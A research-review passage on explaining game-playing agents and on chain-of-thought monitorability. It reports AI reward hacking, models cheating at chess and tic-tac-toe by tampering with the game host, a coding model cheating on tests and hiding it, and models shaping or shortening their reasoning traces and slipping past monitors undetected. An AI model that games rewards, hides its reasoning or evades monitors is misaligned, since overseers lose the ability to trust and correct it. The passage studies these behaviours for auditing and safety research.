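*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) describes several direct tests of whether explanations help people find faults. In one, Olson and colleagues (2021) masked pixels so that a Space Invaders agent could not see the position of its own ship. They showed non-experts counterfactual states, which are altered images of the game in which the agent would have chosen a different action. The share of people who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90%.

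That is a large improvement, and the participants didn't need to understand neural networks. But the researchers had planted a single, severe fault. A rare weakness like KataGo's would be much harder to reveal this way, because someone would first have to choose a game state where it matters.

Interactive methods let users choose which parts of an agent's behaviour to examine. ASQ-IT, for example, answers repeated queries about that behaviour, and in its user study this helped people identify faulty behaviour. In one experiment, however, people who watched a fixed selection of clips from important moments formed more correct first hypotheses than those who used ASQ-IT. The advantage of querying appeared only after participants had tested and revised their hypotheses.

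This makes sense because someone who doesn't yet suspect a problem with loops has no reason to ask about them. A selection of clips can suggest a hypothesis, but queries are better for checking it. Users of another system that let them edit an agent's inputs often didn't know where to start.

Rachum and colleagues propose a stricter test called EvalXRL. A language model acting as a programmer gets a deliberately broken agent and one explanation method, and tries to repair the agent. Leaving aside a rule that keeps the main score between 0 and 1, each attempt gets

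(P_repaired − P_broken) / (P_healthy − P_broken)

where P is the agent's performance on its task. If the broken agent earns 20 points, the healthy one 100 and the repaired one 80, the score is 0.75. The method gets credit only for the improvement over what the same programmer achieves without it. If that is 0.60, the explanations contributed 0.15.

One planned fault is in the discount factor, which reduces a reward's value for each step the agent must take to reach it. In a grid with treasures worth 10 points and 1 point, the factor should be 0.99, but the broken agent trains with 0.3. A large treasure three steps away is then worth 10 × 0.3³, or 0.27, and a small one next to the agent is worth 0.3, so the agent picks up the small one. With the correct factor, the values would be about 9.7 and 0.99.

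An observer could describe this agent as greedy or as unable to see distant treasures, and both descriptions would fit its moves. The explanation that leads to the right fix gets a higher repair score. A lucky repair could still score well, because the programmer never has to name the cause. The researchers also predict that at least one method will make repairs worse by drawing attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause.

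Rachum and colleagues published EvalXRL as a proposal, without results. Its planned tasks are a treasure grid, data-centre cooling and traffic lights, so even good results would be indirect evidence about strong game players.

### Reading a plan out of a Sokoban player

Some researchers try to recover the procedure itself from the network's activations. They have made the most progress with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and a good player has to plan ahead.

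*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned from rewards alone, with no built-in search and no model of how the game works. The network has three layers, and each keeps 32 numbers for every square of an 8-by-8 board. It updates these numbers three times before each move.

The researchers trained linear probes on the network's activations at each square to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto the square, if it ever did, and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The probes did far better than similar ones that saw only the board, so the network had evidently computed a good deal about its own future moves.

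The decoded directions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they meet. In one example, the arrows first follow an attractive route that is blocked, then switch to a longer one. When Bush and colleagues made the player wait for five turns, the decoded plans became more accurate as the network kept updating.

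To test whether the plans affect the moves, they built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The network normally takes the short one. At each square they wanted to change, they replaced the activations g with

g + w

where w is the direction that the probe had learned for an answer such as "right" or "never". They added "never" along the short route and an arrow at the start of the long one. The table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, the researchers added random directions of similar size.

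| Layer changed | Player's route: probe, random | Box's route: probe, random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6%, 33.7% | 56.2%, 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1%, 29.8% | 72.7%, 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8%, 27.8% | 80.6%, 4.1% |

The results for the player's route look better but are harder to interpret. Success varied so much among the five random controls in layer 3 that at least one must have worked in over two-thirds of the levels. Almost any disturbance on the short route may sometimes send the player the other way. The box result in layer 3 is much easier to interpret, because random directions almost never worked there.

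An auditor can use these plans almost like a reasoning trace. They exist before the move, anyone can compare them with the board, and changing them changes what the player does. They can also contain visible errors, such as a route with a missing arrow. However, the researchers had to choose in advance which two quantities to look for, and the probes don't show how the network arrives at a plan.

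### How the network builds its plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went further with a very similar Sokoban network, inspecting all 96 channels in its three layers by hand. They often didn't need a probe, because in many channels a high number at a square means that a box or the player will leave that square in a particular direction. They call these path channels.

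They then examined the kernels, small grids of weights that carry activations from one square to its neighbours. Together, these produce a recognisable planning procedure:

1. **Start.** Weights that detect boxes, targets and the player activate path channels on or beside them.
2. **Extend.** If a channel for "push right" is active at one square, a kernel activates it at the next square to the right. Another kernel works backward from the target. Weaker kernels allow turns, so the plan tends to go straight until something blocks it.
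3. **Retreat.** Walls produce negative numbers. The same kernels carry these back along a blocked route and erase its last steps, which gives another route a chance to grow.
4. **Choose.** When two directions compete at a square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

Several experiments support this account. When the researchers erased what the 59 path channels had stored from the previous step, the share of levels that the network solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%. This difference is not just due to the number of channels, since erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the share by 41.3%.

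They also tested the retreat step directly. In one level, the plan runs into a wall and has to back up before it finds the right route. When they made the negative numbers at the wall positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. The researchers' account implied this kind of mistake in advance, which is stronger evidence than showing only that an activation matters.

The account also implies a bias in how the network chooses routes. Training penalizes every step, but the path channels don't store a route's length. The network prefers short routes mostly because they connect a box to a target sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it choose the longer of two paths.

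### Repairing a failure on larger boards

The most useful result for an auditor is a failure that the researchers could both explain and repair. The network, trained on 10-by-10 boards, failed on a 16-by-16 level with a long zigzag route. If the kernels build a route one square at a time, they may be too weak to sustain one that long. As a rough illustration, if each square passed on 90% of its activation, only about 4% would remain after 30 squares.

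After Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the relevant weights by 1.2, the network solved the level and similar ones up to 25 by 25. In the illustration, the same change would turn 90% into 108%, so the signal would no longer fade. With a factor of 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40 level. They didn't retrain it or show it any examples of large boards.

KataGo's developers added examples without knowing the network's procedure, and new adversaries found variations that the examples had not covered. In Sokoban, by contrast, knowing the procedure suggested which weights to change. The comparison somewhat favors the Sokoban repair, since nobody was searching for new ways to defeat the repaired network.

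The final part of the original network accepts only boards of the size it trained on, so the researchers replaced it with a small probe that picks the next move. On ordinary boards, the probe agreed with the original part about 78% of the time. The probe could have caused some failures on large boards, but it can't explain the repair, because it was in place before and after the weights changed.

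The researchers describe even this account as partial. They could not label 21 of the 96 channels. They also checked how well a simple model based on the board and the player's later moves could predict the channels' activations. The correlation was 66% for channels that track boxes, 48% for those that combine several directions, and not much lower, at 40%, for those without a label.

The researchers regard these correlations as lower bounds, because a simple model can't capture routes that the network considered and rejected. That is reasonable, but it means the labels leave much of the detail unexplained. The analysis also excludes one kind of memory in the network, although disrupting that memory reduced performance by about 21%.

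### Looking ahead in chess

Chess networks are much larger. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) examined a Leela network, a 15-layer transformer with about 109 million parameters, playing without search. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares.

Cruz used chess puzzles that have one winning move and a known best continuation. The main technique, activation patching, works as follows:

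1. Give the network the puzzle and record its probability for the winning move.
2. Make a small change to the position so that this move is no longer best, and record the activations.
3. Return to the original puzzle, but replace the activations at one square in one layer with those from the changed position.
4. Measure how much the probability of the winning move falls.

If it falls a lot, the network was using information stored at that square. Jenner and colleagues found in 2024 that the square the player would move to on their next turn often matters, even though the network is only choosing the current move. That turn is the third move of the sequence, counting moves by both sides. Cruz also found effects for the fifth move, and weaker signs of an effect for the seventh.

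Part of the mechanism is an attention head in layer 12, a component that copies information between squares. In some puzzles, it carries information from the square of the third move back to the square of the first. Patching this head had the largest effect in puzzles where the opponent's reply captures the piece that has just moved, roughly halving the odds of the winning move. In puzzles where all three moves go to different squares, no single head had a strong effect.

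Cruz also used 609 puzzles with two promising lines of play. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network switch to the other, which is consistent with comparing alternatives. Patching showed no significant direct role for squares used only by the opponent's replies, although probes could decode those moves from the activations.

This is decent evidence that the network uses information about later moves, but it explains far less than the work on Sokoban. Researchers know some of the squares and heads that matter in certain kinds of puzzle, but they have no procedure for predicting what the network will play in an ordinary position, let alone which positions it will misjudge. The evidence for the seventh move is particularly weak because the probe's accuracy was low, though better than on an untrained network.

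Expert attention was a bigger obstacle than computing power. All of Cruz's experiments took two days on one consumer graphics card, but Cruz had to sort puzzles by the pattern of squares involved because the network handled different patterns differently. The Sokoban work required someone to interpret 96 channels, and the Go study needed an expert who could identify the last chance to save a group. Taufeeque and colleagues did find similar channels in four other Sokoban networks with a simple automatic method, so some of the labour carries over once someone has worked out what to look for.

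Cruz's main set of chess puzzles contains positions that Leela solves and weaker networks find difficult, so the results describe successful look-ahead rather than the errors an audit would examine. Running the same experiments on puzzles that Leela gets wrong could show whether it never represents the winning continuation or represents it but ranks another move higher.

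## How training for reward changes the written trace

Developers now train language models by reinforcement learning too, so the contrast between a network trained to win and a language model that writes down its reasoning is less sharp than it seems. Many recent models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, are reasoning models. They first learn to continue text, then go through a further stage of training in which they write a long trace, give an answer and receive a reward that depends on the answer.

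In a common version of this stage, the model writes several traces and answers for the same problem, and software scores each answer. When the problem is a game, the score can be the result, as it was for AlphaZero. Training then makes every token of the better attempts more likely and every token of the worse ones less likely. Unlike AlphaZero's training, this affects everything the model writes before a move as well as the move itself.

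The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) points out that when training rewards only the final answer, it treats the trace much as it treats activations. Training changes the text only according to how well it leads to a rewarded answer, without scoring the text itself.

### What a reward for the result leaves free

Suppose developers reward a poker agent only for the chips it wins, and three of its traces for the flush hand end in a fold. In the first, the agent counts nine hearts among 46 unseen cards and compares its 20% chance of completing the flush with the 25% it needs to call. The second reads "weak draw, bad price", and in the third the agent discusses the opponent's personality at length. All three earn the same reward, although an auditor could check the reasoning only in the first. If the developers also penalise long traces to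 save computing time, training favours the four-word version, provided the agent can do the calculation without writing it out.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, measured how such a penalty affects a trace's usefulness to a reader. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to answer correctly in fewer words. On a set of hard science questions, its average trace shrank from about 71 sentences to 24. Another language model rated the traces from 0 to 4 for how much of the necessary reasoning they contained and how easy they were to follow. The combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48.

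Much of the original text was probably unnecessary, since the loss is small for such a large cut. But an average can hide the removal of a single line that an audit may depend on.

Training on results could also make the text harder to read. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models trained on outcomes drifted away from ordinary English. The habit of using words normally, which models learn from human text, counteracts this drift. In Dai and colleagues' poker experiments, a model later trained only on game results kept its professional style of explanation even as its play got worse.

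Some of the reasoning has to appear in the text because a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, passes information only from earlier layers to later ones. To use the result of a late layer as input to an early one, the model has to write a token and read it back. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the layers can perform must therefore pass through the trace. Readers may still not understand those tokens, and the trace may leave out anything the model can work out without writing.

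A model can even learn to act like another without learning its reasoning. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) trained small models on a stronger model's actions and left the reasoning blank. When allowed to reason again, the small models acted like the stronger model but reasoned in their own style. One small model's success rate on AppWorld, a set of multistep computer tasks, rose from 7% to 18%. Unlike the models that Ma and colleagues trained on StarCraft orders without the reasoning, this model also writes a trace, which an auditor could easily mistake for the source of a skill it learned from actions alone. The experiment doesn't rule out that the trace has some influence, though.

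### When the reward grades the text

Developers could instead reward good reasoning directly, which researchers call process supervision. But the agent may learn to write whatever scores well. If a grader gives points for correct pot odds, a poker agent can earn them by adding the calculation to a call it would have made anyway.

Google tested the effect on reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. It used a small training run that was not part of any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. The share of hacks that the trace did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% after training that graded the trace. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26% in relative terms, while vocabulary related to hacking fell by 61%.

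In a comparable run where the grader could not see the trace, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence, at least in this one setting, that grading the trace caused the model to stop mentioning hacking.

The damage may depend on how strong the pressure is. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded traces while training some of its models, and concluded that the effects were unlikely to be substantial. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found OpenAI's evidence mostly persuasive, saying it removed 80% of the extra concern about risk that the incident would otherwise have caused.

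### Monitorability is weaker than faithfulness

Much of this research is about monitorability rather than faithfulness. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute defines monitorability as how well an observer can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. This includes detecting mistakes.

A trace can be useful to a monitor without being faithful, just as an explanation can help a reader predict a move without describing its cause. A trace could also contain the whole calculation but be useless to a monitor because it is written in a private shorthand.

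An engine can often detect a bad move in a game, so an auditor mainly needs the trace to explain the move. High monitorability is not enough for this, but low monitorability is still a problem because the auditor cannot check relevant reasoning that the trace leaves out.

### The trend during 2026

In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* tested whether 13 models could follow instructions about their own traces, such as writing only in lowercase or avoiding certain words, while solving ordinary problems. Success rates ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often noted in the trace that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. These results were encouraging because a model that cannot shape its reasoning on request probably can't reliably conceal things in it either, although following a rule about lowercase letters is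 a rather indirect test of that.

Larger models had somewhat more control, while longer reasoning reduced it. Reinforcement learning also reduced it, at least in a small open model trained on mathematics, whose success rate fell by more than a factor of ten.

The sample may have missed an exception. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out before the test existed, has more control over its trace than any current model.

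By November, OpenAI's outlook on monitorability had worsened. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two proxies for monitorability: how much a model can solve without writing its reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes. An increase in either makes the trace less dependable. Some architecture changes improved unwritten reasoning, as did lower perplexity (better text prediction) before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase the model's control over its trace.

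The March result for reinforcement learning was the opposite. The two results are compatible if the effect depends on what the training rewards, since a model trained only on mathematics may lose some of its ability to follow instructions about style. Neither study shows that training on outcomes always makes traces more or less controllable. OpenAI describes both proxies as imperfect but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their traces.

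In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that, in AISI's tests of models before release, many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, by the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技 (2026), gives some of the figures. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model in the tests.

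*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reaches a similar conclusion with a wider mix of tasks. It estimates that the task length at which Astra succeeds half the time without written reasoning is probably 15–40 minutes of human work. The estimate is very uncertain because Astra solved nearly every task in the test set. The same researchers' earlier median forecast was that models could exceed 7 minutes by 2028.

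These figures indicate that Astra needs written reasoning for fewer problems than its predecessors did, and editing experiments found that such reasoning affects the answer most when a model needs it. Chess players rarely spend 40 minutes on a move. Minutes of mathematics don't convert directly into minutes of chess, but a model like this could plausibly settle many ordinary positions before it writes anything. The fourth condition, that the written steps influenced the choice, would then fail more often.

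draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, cites a news report that Astra is a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly. If so, it can take more consecutive steps before it has to write anything.

Astra's traces are also shorter in practice and "often omit or weaken the evidence the monitor needs", according to OpenAI's model card, as quoted by the technology news site The Stack. The card adds that Astra can adjust its trace to reduce detection when told about the monitoring or instructed to evade it. AISI likewise found that recent models are better at leaving out specified content on request, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI used explicit instructions, so its test doesn't show how often models do this unprompted.

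AISI also measured how often models got around a monitor that reads only actions. Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs. Of the attempts it carried out in the least protected simulated environment, 45% succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Such evasion matters less for board games, where the record contains every move and the rules define exactly what each one does.

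### Summaries in place of traces

Proprietary models often return only a summary of their reasoning, or none of it, so an auditor may never receive the trace. For this reason, Chen and colleagues could analyse the traces of only 14 of their 27 four-in-a-row players.

Summaries can carry a lot of useful information. A small model's success rate on AppWorld rose from 7% to 48% when Kopiczko and colleagues trained it on the actions of GPT-5.6 Luna and the summaries that OpenAI provides. But a summary that helps another model act well may still leave out information an auditor needs.

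Korbak and colleagues worry that publishing every trace would put companies under pressure to train their models to write harmless-looking traces, which could make the traces less truthful. They don't recommend for or against publication. Giving auditors private access to the full traces would avoid much of that pressure.

### Testing motives from outside

When neither the trace nor the network's internals are available, researchers can still change the game and watch how the agent's choices change. Gerson and Aditya studied why models cheat this way. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro played chess and a version of tic-tac-toe where the goal is four in a row on a 6-by-6 board. The models could run commands on the computer that hosted the game, so they could tamper with it instead of playing.

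The tic-tac-toe prompt told the model to get the highest score it could. A win earned 10 points, and a draw or a loss cost 1. The model first played a practice game against a very strong opponent. In the official game, it could also buy a hint that gave the best next move. Gerson and Aditya varied the price of the hint and calculated

hints / (hints + attempts to cheat)

where each game counts once, according to which the model did first. If a model cheated regardless of the alternatives, the price would make no difference. In all three models, the ratio instead fell roughly in a straight line as hints became more expensive. At 11 points they almost never bought one, because a win would then leave them with −1, the same as a loss. Weaker models, including o3-mini, often bought hints even at that price.

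This is decent evidence that the stronger models weigh costs when deciding whether to cheat, although each price had only 20 runs. It is weaker evidence of their ultimate goals. They were prompted to maximise points, so a model pursuing points for their own sake would look the same as one trying to please the user. A higher price also limits how many hints a model can buy, which makes honest play less likely to win as well as more expensive.

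Gerson and Aditya then replayed runs from before and after each of the model's actions to see which actions changed the outcome. In o3's runs, a failed attempt to read the opponent's code made later cheating more likely, although the attempt returned only an error message. GPT-5 showed no such effect. The summary of o3's reasoning at the time of the attempt mentions wanting to avoid hints to maximise its score. That suggests a motive, but the researchers did not test it, and they describe the work as preliminary.

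The same idea works for an ordinary mistake. In the flush hand, researchers could keep the pot at 90 chips and vary the cost of the call. An agent that acts on an equity of 35% should call up to about 48 chips, while one that acts on the correct 20% should stop at about 22. An agent that calls with every flush draw will call above both amounts. With enough repeated runs, researchers could tell the three agents apart without reading a trace.

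### Rewarding text that reveals the answer

Anwar and colleagues propose a training stage that makes traces more informative without telling the model what a monitor is looking for. For each prompt x, the model writes n traces, each followed by an output. A trace z with output o earns

(1/L) [log p(o | x, z) − log ((1/n) Σₖ p(o | x, zₖ))]

where L is the length of the output in tokens and the sum runs over all n traces. The reward is high when the output is much more likely after its own trace than after the average trace for the same prompt. Averaged over many samples, this estimates mutual information, the amount that the trace reveals about the output beyond what the prompt already reveals.

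Suppose that in the flush hand, two of four traces give 35% and two give 18%, and that the agent calls 90% of the time after the higher figure and 10% of the time after the lower one. Its average probability of calling is 50%, so a 35% trace followed by a call earns ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.59. An agent that always calls, whatever it writes, has the same probability of calling after every trace, so it earns ln 1, or zero. The reward therefore targets something close to the fourth condition. It doesn't require the text to be true, since a wrong 35% can earn as much as a correct figure.

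The researchers add two safeguards. They concentrate training on the least informative traces, so that the model can't raise its average by improving only the good ones. They also penalise the model for changing which outputs follow a given trace, which discourages it from giving words a private meaning.

On the model with shortened traces, the method recovered 56% of the lost score on the hard science questions and kept 80% of the reduction in length. The researchers also tried it on a coding model they had trained to cheat on tests and hide the cheating. The share of cheating solutions that a monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4%, with a false alarm rate of 3.9%. Rewarding longer traces alone raised the share caught to only 3.9%.

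The model also cheated in 26.6% of solutions, down from 86.3%. Most of the change came from the model reasoning differently and writing honest code, rather than admitting to the same cheating. This is welcome in a coding assistant but complicates an audit, because the training changes the behaviour that the auditor wanted to explain.

The evidence that individual steps came to matter more is weaker. Anwar and colleagues measured the share of traces in which adding at least one passage clearly shifted the probability of the final answer by more than ten percentage points. For the model with shortened traces, this share rose from 37.4% to at most 41.9%, with heavily overlapping margins of error. It was also 41.9% before any shortening. In each case, most traces had no single passage with a large measured effect.

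None of the paper's main experiments used a game, and it leaves agents that act over many steps to future work. In games, the method might also encourage an agent to vary its moves in a position where only one of them wins. If three of the four poker traces lead to a call and one to a fold, the fold earns a reward of ln(0.9/0.3), or 1.10, while each call earns only 0.25. The method caps the highest rewards in each group, which reduces this difference but might not remove the incentive.

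### Rewarding text that predicts other answers

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, reward a trace for helping a reader predict what the model would do in a different situation. One version builds on the hint tests:

1. Record the model's trace and answer with a planted hint, and its answer without one.
2. Give another model, called the simulator, the trace and answer from the version with the hint, and have it predict the other answer.
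3. If the prediction is wrong, have the original model rewrite its trace to state the hint's influence correctly, and check the new version with the simulator.
4. Train the model to write the traces that led to correct predictions and avoid those that did not.

A trace fails if it hides the influence of a hint that changed the answer, or if it blames a hint that had no effect. The main score is accordingly

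√(share of real influences detected × (1 − share of false alarms))

Training raised this by about 35 points. In a second version, the simulator had to predict answers to related questions with no planted hint, and its accuracy rose by only about 2 points. The method also did not carry over to hints that argue against an answer.

This suggests that the model mostly learned to report a particular kind of influence. Like process supervision, the method grades the text, but it rewards a trace for predicting what the model does, so fluent arithmetic alone would not be enough. The data were questions on logic, ethics, law and general knowledge, with no games.

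A chess version could reuse the test of giving the pawn a second defender. The bishop-trading model would earn nothing for its usual explanation, which would lead the simulator to the wrong prediction, but would earn the reward for saying "I trade whenever I can." Most blunders don't come from such a simple rule, so the 2-point gain on ordinary questions is probably a better guide to what to expect for them than the 35-point gain. The simulator would also have to know chess well enough to follow an explanation.
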